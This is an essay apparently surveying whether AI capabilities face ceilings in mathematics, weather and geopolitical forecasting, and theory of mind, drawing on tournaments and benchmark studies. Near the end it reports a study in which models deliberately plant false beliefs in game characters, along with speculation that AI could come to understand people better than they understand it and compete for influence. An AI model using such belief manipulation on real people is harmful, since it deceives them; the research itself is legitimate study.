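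Patel's prediction depends on AI research being enough like mathematics. Some of it is, because a developer can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate. But a large experiment takes weeks and uses scarce chips, while checking a proof is quick and needs little computing power. Mukunda (2026) argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that mathematics is one of a few fields with plentiful data, rapid feedback and clear answers, and that progress elsewhere will be slower. Williams likewise thinks models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

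### How much the results say about other hard problems

Experts' sense of difficulty was a poor guide to what AI could do in mathematics. Shortly before the Riemann proof, Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. After Navier–Stokes, a group of forecasters with strong records gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026. One such miss is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since events with a 10% chance do happen, but in most of the surprises in 2026, AI did better than expected.

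We should be careful about generalising from famous successes, because failures attract less attention. In September OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem and announced a solution to only one, although it moved agents away from the others once Navier–Stokes looked promising. AI has solved some problems that humans had long failed to solve, so a long record of human failure doesn't show that a problem is nearly impossible, but the remaining problems may still be hard.

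Solving problems is also only part of a mathematician's job. In October 2026 dynomight estimated that AI made them about 50% more productive, even though it could often do hours of work in minutes. If AI did its share instantly, a 50% gain would mean, by Amdahl's law, that the other tasks took two-thirds of the original time. Those tasks include choosing what to prove and understanding the result. Tao worries that people will learn less if AI does the hard part, and compares this to having a machine lift your weights at the gym.

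The formal limits have not changed. The most important open question about them is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that can be solved with work that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. If P equaled NP, even the courier with 20-digit weights would have a method that avoids exponential growth. Most computer scientists think the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

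AI may well settle P versus NP too. Herbst (2026) reports in *167 Years, Then a Week* that in November Anthropic released a proof of a result that computer scientists had long treated as a warm-up for the problem. In September a reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2026) had already challenged its statement that P versus NP would not be solved "anytime soon". If an AI proved that P and NP are different, the barrier would be proven, and it would apply to every later AI as well.

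In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. A superintelligence could not do this either, but it could still be much better than people at finding bugs in the programs people actually write.

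## Forecasting the weather and world events: tasks with a low ceiling

The limit on weather forecasting comes from measurement, rather than from logic like Turing's. Forecasters understand the physics of the atmosphere well, but they never know its exact state because their instruments are imprecise and far apart. Small errors in the starting data then grow exponentially because the weather is chaotic.

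If a forecast starts with an error of size E, the error after time t is about E × e^(λt), where λ is the rate at which errors grow in that system. The forecast stops being useful once the error reaches some size D, such as the difference between a sunny afternoon and a thunderstorm. Solving for the time gives

t = ln(D/E)/λ.

The useful range therefore grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy. Suppose errors double every two days, so that λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Making measurements ten times as accurate then extends the range by (ln 10)/0.35, or about 6.6 days. Making them a thousand times as accurate extends it by only about 20 days.

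Real weather is harder still to forecast, because tiny errors grow faster than large ones. An error about a single cloud may double in an hour, while an error about a storm system takes days. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy therefore adds less time than the one before. If the first added 6.6 days and each later one added half as much as the last, endless improvements would add only 13.2 days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere has a limit of this kind, and meteorologists usually put it at about two weeks for day-to-day weather. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that starting data ten times as accurate would extend the useful range of forecasts, about ten days, by up to five days.

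Heninger and Johnson point out that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they can't predict its course. Nobody knows whether it will rain in Madrid on 14 July next year, but July there will almost certainly be hotter than January.

### What AI has added to weather forecasts

Conventional weather models use the equations of physics to calculate how the air will move. For decades, their useful range has grown by about a day every ten years. Heninger and Johnson guess that this steady progress comes from applying exponentially more computing power to a problem that gets exponentially harder.

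AI models instead use decades of weather records to learn how one day's weather leads to the next. In December 2024 Ilan Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that their model GenCast beat the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97% of 1,320 measures. GenCast produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes. The European Centre began running its own AI model in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. In December 2025 the American weather agency NOAA introduced a set of AI models and reported that forecasts from its AI ensemble stayed useful for 18 to 24 hours longer than those from the conventional one.

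Gaining an extra day used to take about a decade. But if errors double every two days, forecasters could also gain a day by making their starting data 1.4 times as accurate. An extra day is valuable to people in the path of a hurricane, but it doesn't change the two-week limit.

One experiment seemed to break the limit, but it relied on knowing the later weather, which no real forecaster does. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim took GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, and adjusted its starting data for dates in 2020 until its forecasts fitted the weather that followed. The error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. Some of the adjustments only compensated for GraphCast's own flaws, since the same starting data helped a different AI model much less.

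In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that the AI model Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so anyone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the weather is predictable without limit. AI models have brought forecasts closer to the two-week limit, but there is no good evidence yet that a forecaster could pass it.

### Predicting a pinball and controlling one

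In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates a limit of this kind for a ball bouncing without friction between three round discs near the top of a pinball table. Each disc has a radius (R) of 2 cm, and the gaps between them (L) are 5 cm. If the ball hits a disc slightly to one side of the expected point, the curved edge sends it off at a slightly different angle, and the error grows as the ball crosses the gap. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which is 5.

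If a camera locates the ball to within a hundredth of a millimetre, the error grows to about 3 cm after five bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Even with an initial error 100,000 times smaller, the width of an atom, the prediction fails after 12 bounces. Quantum mechanics rules out doing much better. Heninger concludes that a superintelligence might beat people at predicting eight bounces, by designing better cameras or more precise parts, but that it would soon reach the ceiling too.

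Yet some people are very good at pinball. Heninger explains that professionals avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. In the online discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, several readers argued that this undermines his conclusion, because he found a limit on prediction, not on the score. One quoted the writer Gwern, who says professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they are tired.

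The same discussion includes a more general argument that fast control can make up for poor prediction. Experimental fusion reactors use fairly simple automatic systems that react very quickly to hold a chaotic, extremely hot gas in place. A rigid pendulum will even balance upside down, without any prediction, if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects to the argument from chaos on the grounds that if the world's unpredictability prevented good planning, people couldn't plan either. The important question is whether people have already found most of the regularities that exist, and we can't answer it with chaos theory.

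These replies are right that a low ceiling on forecasting doesn't imply a low ceiling on getting results. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without a weather forecast, and a government that insures bank deposits can prevent most bank runs without predicting any. But controlling a system requires a way to act on it quickly and forcefully enough. The pinball player has flippers, and nobody has anything similar for a hurricane. Deposit insurance takes legal authority and a lot of money, which intelligence alone doesn't provide. Limits on prediction would therefore matter most for a superintelligence that had little power to intervene.

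### How to score a forecast

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour at every scale, from molecules to societies, and says that we can predict some human behaviour long in advance. But nobody has an equation for elections, so nobody can calculate the ceiling on predicting them as Heninger did for pinball. Researchers have to look for it in forecasters' scores.

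The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. A forecaster gives an event a probability f. If the event happens, the score is (1 − f)², and if it doesn't, the score is f², so lower is better. If the event's true chance is p, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term, p(1 − p), is the irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's own mistake. If the true chance is 70%, a perfect forecaster says 70% and has an expected score of 0.21. A forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.22, and a forecast of 50% has one of 0.25.

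Those scores are so close that luck easily hides the difference. The perfect forecaster would need to answer about 340 questions like this one before her expected lead over the person who says 60% was twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

The floor also depends on the information available. Suppose the polls put a candidate's chance at 70%, but a week of local reporting would show that it is either 95% or 45%, with equal probability. A perfect forecaster who did the reporting would expect a score of about 0.15, the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.45 × 0.55. A perfect forecaster who only read the polls would expect 0.21. One reader in the pinball discussion makes the same point about a tossed coin, which is pure chance to most people but not to a robot watching it with a high-speed camera.

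### Testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They leave open how much to allow for poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

Groups of people seem to be well calibrated. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, describes a study of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms, where events given a p% probability happened about p% of the time. However, the researchers found consistent errors in some important areas.

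But good calibration doesn't show that forecasters are near the ceiling. In one recent tournament, a third of the yes-or-no questions turned out "yes". Someone who answered 33% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.22, but their forecasts would have given no information about which events were more likely. To test the prediction, researchers have to give people and machines the same questions.

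The forecasting platform Metaculus does this in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 tournament. Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters for their records. They answered 99 questions on subjects such as petrol prices, elections and global temperatures, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. AI bots answered the same questions without seeing the professionals' answers. Metaculus chose the best ten bots by their results on other questions, so that a bot couldn't join the team through luck on these 99. It then combined each team's forecasts, taking the median for yes-or-no questions.

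The score for each question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the probability the bots gave to what actually happened and h is the probability the humans gave it. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome 82% as much probability as the humans did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) adds results from the latest season.

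| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability as a share of the humans' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6 to 6 | 99.7% |

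The p-value for summer 2026 is 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. The interval in the last row, which follows from that p-value, is wider than the one for spring. So although the gap was smaller in the summer, Metaculus was less certain of its true size. The bots may already be slightly ahead, or still several points behind.

The bots' scores got worse between late 2024 and mid-2025 and then jumped. Better models are part of the reason for the jump, and so are better programs built around them, which divide a question into parts, search for news repeatedly and combine several forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research up to May, estimates that such a program improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

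The best human forecasters still beat the best individual bots. In the summer season, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, presumably because the weaker ones moved the median away from the right answer.

FutureEval is a fairly close test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because the bots faced a team of trained people. According to the review, professionals use language models too, so the bots were competing against people with AI assistance. But many of the questions had nothing to do with geopolitics, and all the questions in the spring season were about events in the next few months. On this evidence, the prediction has held so far, since AI has caught up with the best human teams but hasn't clearly passed them.

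### Superforecasters and ForecastBench

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' political and economic predictions and reported in 2005 that the predictions were barely better than guesses. He later found a small group of people who consistently predicted well, whom he called superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, of which he is president, compares them with AI on a test called ForecastBench.

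In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Half of ForecastBench's questions are about data series such as share prices, where a computer's ability to process large amounts of data helps. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and are often about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these market questions.

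Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that an infallible oracle would score 100 on the test's index, and someone who always said 50% would score 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Harford observes that both people and computers are much closer to guesswork than to perfection.

They may not be far from the ceiling, though. Harford describes the index as 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score. A perfect forecaster would score 70 if every question had a true chance of either 90% or 10%, but only 54 if the true chances were 70% or 30%. A score of 68.9 could therefore be nearly perfect on one set of questions and mediocre on another. Since nobody knows the true chances, the index can rank forecasters but can't show how close they are to the ceiling.

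The superforecasters' answers also date from 2024. The AI systems answered different, later questions, so the institute used a statistical adjustment to compare them. It admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes stronger objections. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a commercial reason to doubt that AI has caught up. It points out that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although research shows that they do better in teams. It also notes that when an older model, GPT-4.5, could see market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. A model that copies market prices will be about as accurate as the market, even if it can't forecast well on its own.

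It also cites a *Financial Times* test of forecasting the American central bank's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was briefly below 90%. The bank did cut rates, but a forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.0064 on the Brier score, and a single meeting is very little evidence.

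Its objection about teamwork is more serious, but it applies less to FutureEval, where the professionals could confer. The two tests have different weaknesses but gave similar results, so AI is probably now about as good as the best people at short-term questions of this kind.

### Reports of trading profits

Traders have a strong incentive to forecast well, so steady profits could show that a machine beats the combined judgement of the market. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander reports that the founder of one forecasting company told him its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The founder of another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Both companies sell AI forecasts, so they benefit from such claims. Alexander believes the founders but allows that the stock-market result could be luck.

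In a fair market, a trader with no special skill has at most a 35 in 2,000,000 chance, or about 1 in 57,000, of turning $35 into $2 million. Luck is therefore a poor explanation of the first story if we consider only one trader. But if hundreds of thousands of people tried, a few might succeed by luck, and we would hear only about them.

Forecasting competitions provide some independent evidence of skill. An AI from Preseen, the company behind the Kalshi story, came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition. De Neufville (2026) reports that result in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, though he has worked with Preseen. He adds that in late August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer competition, including first. He cautions that these contests are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons.

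Even if the profits came from skill, they needn't have come from better political judgement. A program can profit from speed and volume, by reading the news before other traders do or by checking thousands of small markets that nobody else is watching. A small edge is also enough if the trader can use it many times, as with the player who wins 52% of her rounds.

### A ceiling or a point on a rising curve?

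If people were already close to the irreducible error, AI would catch up with them and then stop improving. But AI that was going to surpass people would also reach their level first, so for a while its scores would look the same in both cases.

Noah Smith, in an essay for Asia Times, describes the AI researcher François Chollet's conjecture that improving intelligence is like making a ball rounder, where every improvement matters less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. This would explain a halt in progress. Smith takes the conjecture seriously but also suggests that politics and economics may follow patterns too complicated for a person to grasp or explain, which he calls "cloud laws". His example is language, which AI models learned to use fluently although linguists had never found simple rules that captured it. If world events follow such patterns, some events look random to us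 only because we don't know the patterns.

De Neufville gives more practical reasons to expect improvement. A year earlier, he had thought language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind partly because he now thinks people often rely on judgement where a full analysis would take too long. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board. Research of this kind lowers the floor itself, like the week of local reporting in the polling example. Some of the systems' remaining faults, such as difficulty reading certain web pages, also look easy to fix.

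Recent progress has been faster than the trend suggested. The review of Metaculus's research quotes a projection that AI would reach parity on ForecastBench around November 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that it had. But the projection's range ran from December 2025 to January 2028, so reaching parity early is hardly surprising, and it doesn't show what will happen afterward.

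Forecasts about AI are the clearest evidence that forecasters have not reached a ceiling everywhere. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and it solved one in September. Random errors should fall on both sides, so forecasters who keep missing in the same direction could improve by correcting for it. Alexander also reports that AI has been worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. The experts he spoke to thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters on these.

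If AI clearly beat professional teams for several seasons, that would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Its lead would have to be large, or come from many more questions, to exceed the margin of error. In the spring, that margin was 3.6 points either way with 99 questions, and shrinking it to one point would take about 1,300 questions.

If the lead never appears, people and AI may both be at the ceiling, or the bots may be copying human opinion from market prices and news reports. Comparing the two teams' answers question by question would help show which. When two forecasters disagree, the Brier score of their average forecast is lower than the average of their scores by a quarter of the squared difference between their forecasts, whatever happens. If one says 60% and the other 80%, the gain is 0.01. So if bots and professionals have equal scores but often disagree, averaging their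 forecasts beats both, and neither team can have reached the best score possible with their combined information. If they nearly always agree, researchers could test whether the bots do as well without seeing market prices and human forecasts.

The most direct test would use events whose true chances are known. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying something close to this with Freeciv, a computer game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can replay the game from the same saved position many times and count how often each outcome follows, which gives them p. They could then calculate the lowest possible Brier score and see how far above it people and AI are. This would show whether forecasters who match the best humans can still have a lot of room to improve, though it would not reveal the ceiling for real elections.

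## Working out what others think: theory of mind in people and machines

Much of daily life depends on working out what one or two other people believe and want. A buyer guesses the lowest price a seller would accept, and a parent tries to tell whether a child is ill or just wants to stay at home. Human ancestors had to do this too, and that history supports three conflicting predictions about machines.

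People may already be close to the limit of how well anyone can work out what others think. According to Bodenhausen and Hugenberg, in *Attention, Perception, Social Cognition*, early humans lived in highly interdependent groups, where few skills were more useful than understanding others. If natural selection has been improving this skill since then, there may be little room left for improvement. Selection did not act on skill at chess or advanced mathematics, so machines' large leads in those fields would be weak evidence of how far they could surpass people at understanding others.

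Another prediction is that further gains in mind-reading would be decisive, as earlier gains may have been when humans pulled ahead of other apes. *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?* credits mind-reading with making humans the most cognitively successful species. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, argues that AI systems could come to understand people better than people understand the systems. He thinks this could matter hugely if they compete with us for influence.

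The remaining prediction is that a superintelligence could be much better than people at working out what others think, because human mind-reading evolved in small groups and people make well-known errors. *Explaining Human Mind-Reading*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, notes that mind-reading also takes a lot of time and concentration. A machine could give its full attention to everyone it dealt with and compare each person with millions of others.

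Long natural selection for mind-reading is weak evidence that people are near the limit of the skill. Selection stops improving a skill when the drawbacks of further improvement outweigh the benefits, and a large brain uses a lot of energy. Cheetahs evolved to run fast, but an ordinary car is faster. People also show lasting differences in mind-reading. *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* (Apperly, Devine and Butterfill, 2026) cites an analysis of 76 studies that followed children over time, in which earlier and later scores on mind-reading tests had a correlation of 0.40, about as high as for general intelligence in early childhood. Such differences would be hard to explain if selection had brought nearly everyone to the limit.

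Natural selection also favours people who can hide what they think. People can get better at both reading others and hiding their own thoughts for thousands of generations without their readings becoming more accurate, so they can be skilled at reading others and still often be wrong. But people evolved to hide their thoughts from other people, not from software that has read ten years of their messages.

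The comparison with apes doesn't show that more mind-reading would be decisive again. An animal that becomes able to learn from others gains access to everything they know, but it can gain that access only once. Similarly, a person who learns to read can use any library, but she gains much less if she later doubles her reading speed.

### How accurate are people?

The psychologist William Ickes measures what he calls empathic accuracy. He films two people having a conversation. Each then watches the recording alone, writes down what they were thinking or feeling at particular moments, and guesses what the other person wrote for those moments. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* explains that the correct answer must come from the person who had the thought, because nobody else has access to it.

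Judges give each guess two points if it has essentially the same content as the original thought, one if it is similar and none if it is different. Researchers then convert these points into a percentage of the maximum, as described in *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*. Someone whose guesses are similar to four of ten thoughts and different from the other six scores 20%.

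In Meet Innovators' *What Are The Evolutionary Reasons For Not Having 100% Empathy?* (2011), Ickes says that strangers average about 20% at working out each other's thoughts and close friends about 30%, compared with a baseline of about 5%. Married couples do about as well as best friends. In the study of couples, however, men averaged only 20.33% for their partners' thoughts, about the same as strangers.

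The highest score anyone could get from a recording alone is probably well below 100%, so these scores leave less room for improvement than they seem to. Many thoughts leave no trace on a recording. If a woman nods at a friend's story while wondering whether she locked her car, nobody could work that out from the video. Consistent with this, *Reading Between the Minds* found that accuracy varied more between different thoughts of the same person than between readers or between the people they were reading. Friends may do better than strangers because they have more information.

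Some errors do come from the person trying to work out what someone else thinks. According to *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect*, people are less accurate when the truth would threaten the relationship, so a husband may fail to notice that his wife is bored with him. People are also overconfident. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told the University of Chicago Magazine that married couples predict each other's thoughts slightly better than chance but believe they do much better.

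Epley says the same of lie detection. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies of more than 24,000 people and found that they correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One reason may be that people get poor feedback, since they never find out about the most successful lies they hear. A machine would have a similar problem. Developers could train it on cases where the truth later came out, but those would include only the lies that somebody caught.

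People also have trouble with beliefs about beliefs. "Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer" contains one belief, and "her brother knows that Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer" contains two. In 1998 Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall found that adults could follow about four such levels in a story but made far more mistakes at five. Software could keep track of 50 levels, but this would rarely help it understand people, because nobody it dealt with would be thinking at that many levels.

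### The false-belief test

Most tests of theory of mind in AI derive from one that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, which works like the story of Anna's keys. A boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. Children then predict where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. His belief has to be false, because otherwise a child could give the right answer by saying where the chocolate is.

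Most people older than four or five say Maxi will look in the blue cupboard. Apperly and colleagues point out that other answers are possible. For example, Maxi might know that his mother always keeps food in the green cupboard. We rule that out because we know how such stories work, but in real life we have no such conventions to rely on.

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave these stories to language models. According to Wright, he at first found that GPT-3, released in 2020, answered 40% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 answered 95%. In the version of the study he published in 2024, Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model also answered matching control stories correctly. By this standard, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

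Other researchers doubted that the models understood the stories. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made small changes to stories that GPT-3.5 could answer questions about. One story described a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model correctly answered that a person who couldn't see inside would believe the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still answered that the person would expect chocolate.

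In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding false beliefs, misdirection and indirect requests. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, a remark the speaker doesn't realise is hurtful. Further tests suggested that GPT-4 could work out what the speaker knew but avoided giving a definite answer. The same year, Winnie Street and colleagues tested GPT-4 on stories with up to six levels of nested beliefs. It roughly matched adults overall and beat them at the sixth level.

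Models are trained on so much text that it probably includes many versions of the test, and small cues in the wording can affect their answers. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) examined saved copies of open models from different stages of training. The best, a version of OLMo 2, learned to pass the test only late in its initial training. Even then, it did better than chance on false beliefs only if the last sentence used a word like "thinks". When that sentence described where a person "looks", the model did worse than chance, although later training improved this. The word "thinks" also made the model more likely to attribute a false belief to someone who had watched the object move. OLMo 2 is much smaller than the leading models, so they may not share these faults.

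### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write out a series of steps before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested four of them on established stories and on new versions of Ullman's changes. GPT-5 made no mistakes on the false-belief stories or on a set of stories about lies, jokes and bluffs, and only one partial mistake on a test of nested beliefs.

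The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude with reasoning turned off and on, which showed what reasoning added. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes, and it corrected itself only when the researchers asked why. With reasoning on, it got full marks on all but two kinds of altered story.

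No model fully solved those two kinds. In one example, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. The intended answer is that Adu will see the flower as soon as he comes back, because it is in plain view. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the answer is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. But they didn't give these stories to people, some of whom might also say the chest.

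De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new way of working out what others think. Their paper also includes other researchers' results that show a drawback. On one set of reworded stories, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview got every false-belief question right, while GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in this way, got 38.5% right. But when the character's belief was true, o1-preview got only 36% right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-4o. o1-preview apparently treated ordinary questions as trick questions, a weakness that a test of false beliefs alone would have missed.

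Problems like these have left some researchers frustrated with the standard tests. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, report that the psychologist Geoff Bird told a workshop in January to abandon inadequate tests. They add that scientists and engineers still disagree about what theory of mind is.

### Inspectors and rock-paper-scissors

Another way to test theory of mind is with a game in which players must anticipate an opponent's choices. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this with 251 people and 2,099 AI agents, which were separate runs of a few models.

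In an inspection game, participants played an employee who decided in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decided whether to inspect. The employee wanted to work when the employer inspected and shirk when the employer didn't. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's habits and accounted for what the employee would expect it to do. Participants believed they were playing another person.

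With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, people averaged 0.545 per round and GPT-5 averaged 0.533, a difference small enough to be chance. The older GPT-4.1 averaged 0.371, but its average rose to 0.556 when the researchers told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own. GPT-4.1 could anticipate the employer about as well as people could, but it did so only when told to.

The other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that thought at three different depths. In outline, they worked like this:

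- A level 0 program follows its own habits. If it has been playing rock a lot, you should play paper.
- A level 1 program looks at your habits. If you have been playing rock a lot, it will play paper, so you should play scissors.
- A level 2 program expects you to respond to its habits. If it has been playing rock a lot, it will expect paper from you and play scissors, so you should play rock.

The best strategy is to think exactly one level deeper than the opponent. If a level 0 program plays rock, a player who mistakes it for level 2 will also play rock and draw instead of winning, so thinking more deeply can make results worse.

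GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs. People adapted well to the simplest program and partly to the middle one, but not reliably to the most sophisticated. GPT-5 adapted to all three and was the only player whose results improved as the programs became more sophisticated.

The conditions favoured the models. People had three seconds to make each choice in rock-paper-scissors and four in the inspection game, whereas GPT-5 had no time limit. The models could also see the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them. Sohail and colleagues accept that giving people the same history would have made the comparison stronger. GPT-5's lead may therefore come partly from seeing past rounds and having more time to think. On the other hand, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and has released much stronger models since.

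The opponents were also programs with fixed rules, and real people may be harder to predict. How well anyone can do at rock, paper, scissors depends on how predictable the other player is. If someone chooses completely at random, no opponent can expect to do better than break even. If she plays rock 40% of the time and the others 30% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 points a round. A superintelligence that knew only these frequencies couldn't do better.

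### Choosing the same word

Mind-reading also helps people cooperate. Two friends who lose each other in a crowd may both go back to the entrance, because each expects the other to think of it. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) built a game on this idea for pairs of AI agents. Each agent has a profession. Both see the same four words and have to pick the same one without communicating.

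For example, one agent might be a beekeeper and the other a pastry chef. If the words are "hive", "oven", "honey" and "house", the best choice depends on what each agent knows about the other. The researchers told both agents who knew what.

| What the agents know | Best choice | How Gemini 3.1 Pro did |
|---|---|---|
| Both know each other's profession | "Honey", which suits both | Nearly 100% |
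| Only the beekeeper knows the other's profession | "Oven", the chef's own word | Nearly 100% |
| Neither knows the other's profession | "House", which has nothing to do with either | Struggled without guidance |

When only the beekeeper knows, she has to ignore the first word she thinks of, because the chef has no reason to pick it. The chef has to realise that she will do this. Most models managed this only about 20–30% of the time, usually because the better-informed agent failed to account for how little information the other had.

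When neither agent knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a prompt telling it to consider the other agent's identity and knowledge. Most models nearly always failed without that prompt and succeeded only 10–30% of the time with it. Typically, at least one agent chose the word that suited its own profession.

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models but no people, so we can't tell how any of these scores compares with human performance. We can't even be sure that two people would choose "house". A chef who saw "hive" and "honey" might guess that her partner was a beekeeper and choose "honey". Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have had an advantage, because it wrote the scenarios and its partner was a copy of the same model, which would tend to choose the same words.

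### Making someone believe something

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) included people in a test of whether models can give others particular beliefs without talking to them. The player moves characters and objects between rooms. For example, to make Olivia believe that a laptop is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby, the player can put it in the kitchen while she watches, send her out, and then move it to the lobby.

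The researchers set 600 of these tasks in places such as a hospital, a hotel and a wedding reception. They recruited 40 people online, each of whom did 15 tasks. GPT-5 completed 80% of the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 48%. The people did about as well as Sonnet, and GPT-5 was the only one of the six models to beat them. Both people and models succeeded more often at producing true beliefs than false ones.

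However, GPT-5's success rate varied more than the people's did between settings that differed only in names and objects. Slater and colleagues suggest that models may depend more on associations between words and less on a single general ability. The characters also went wherever the player sent them, which real people often don't. GPT-5 beat volunteers paid about £9 an hour, but we don't know from this how it would compare with a stage magician or an experienced fraudster.

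### What would superhuman mind-reading be?

A machine far better than any person at working out what others think would have trouble showing it on most of these tests. Children get nearly everything right on standard false-belief tests by about the age of six, so a perfect score there can't show that a machine is better than an adult. Apperly and colleagues explain that in harder tests, the answer scored as correct is whatever the researchers or most of a sample of people think it is. A machine that noticed something everyone else had missed would lose marks.

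Apperly and colleagues argue that accuracy isn't the only measure of good mind-reading. Evidence about someone's thoughts usually fits many explanations, and people aren't fully rational, so a good mind-reader also has to choose explanations that others find plausible and appropriate. Their example is an office that buys its boss opera tickets for her birthday. She would have enjoyed a wine tasting even more, but that gift would have drawn attention to her liking for alcohol. If success means agreeing with other people, a machine could hardly do much better than the most socially skilled members of a group. But it could match them in thousands of groups with different customs, which no person could do.

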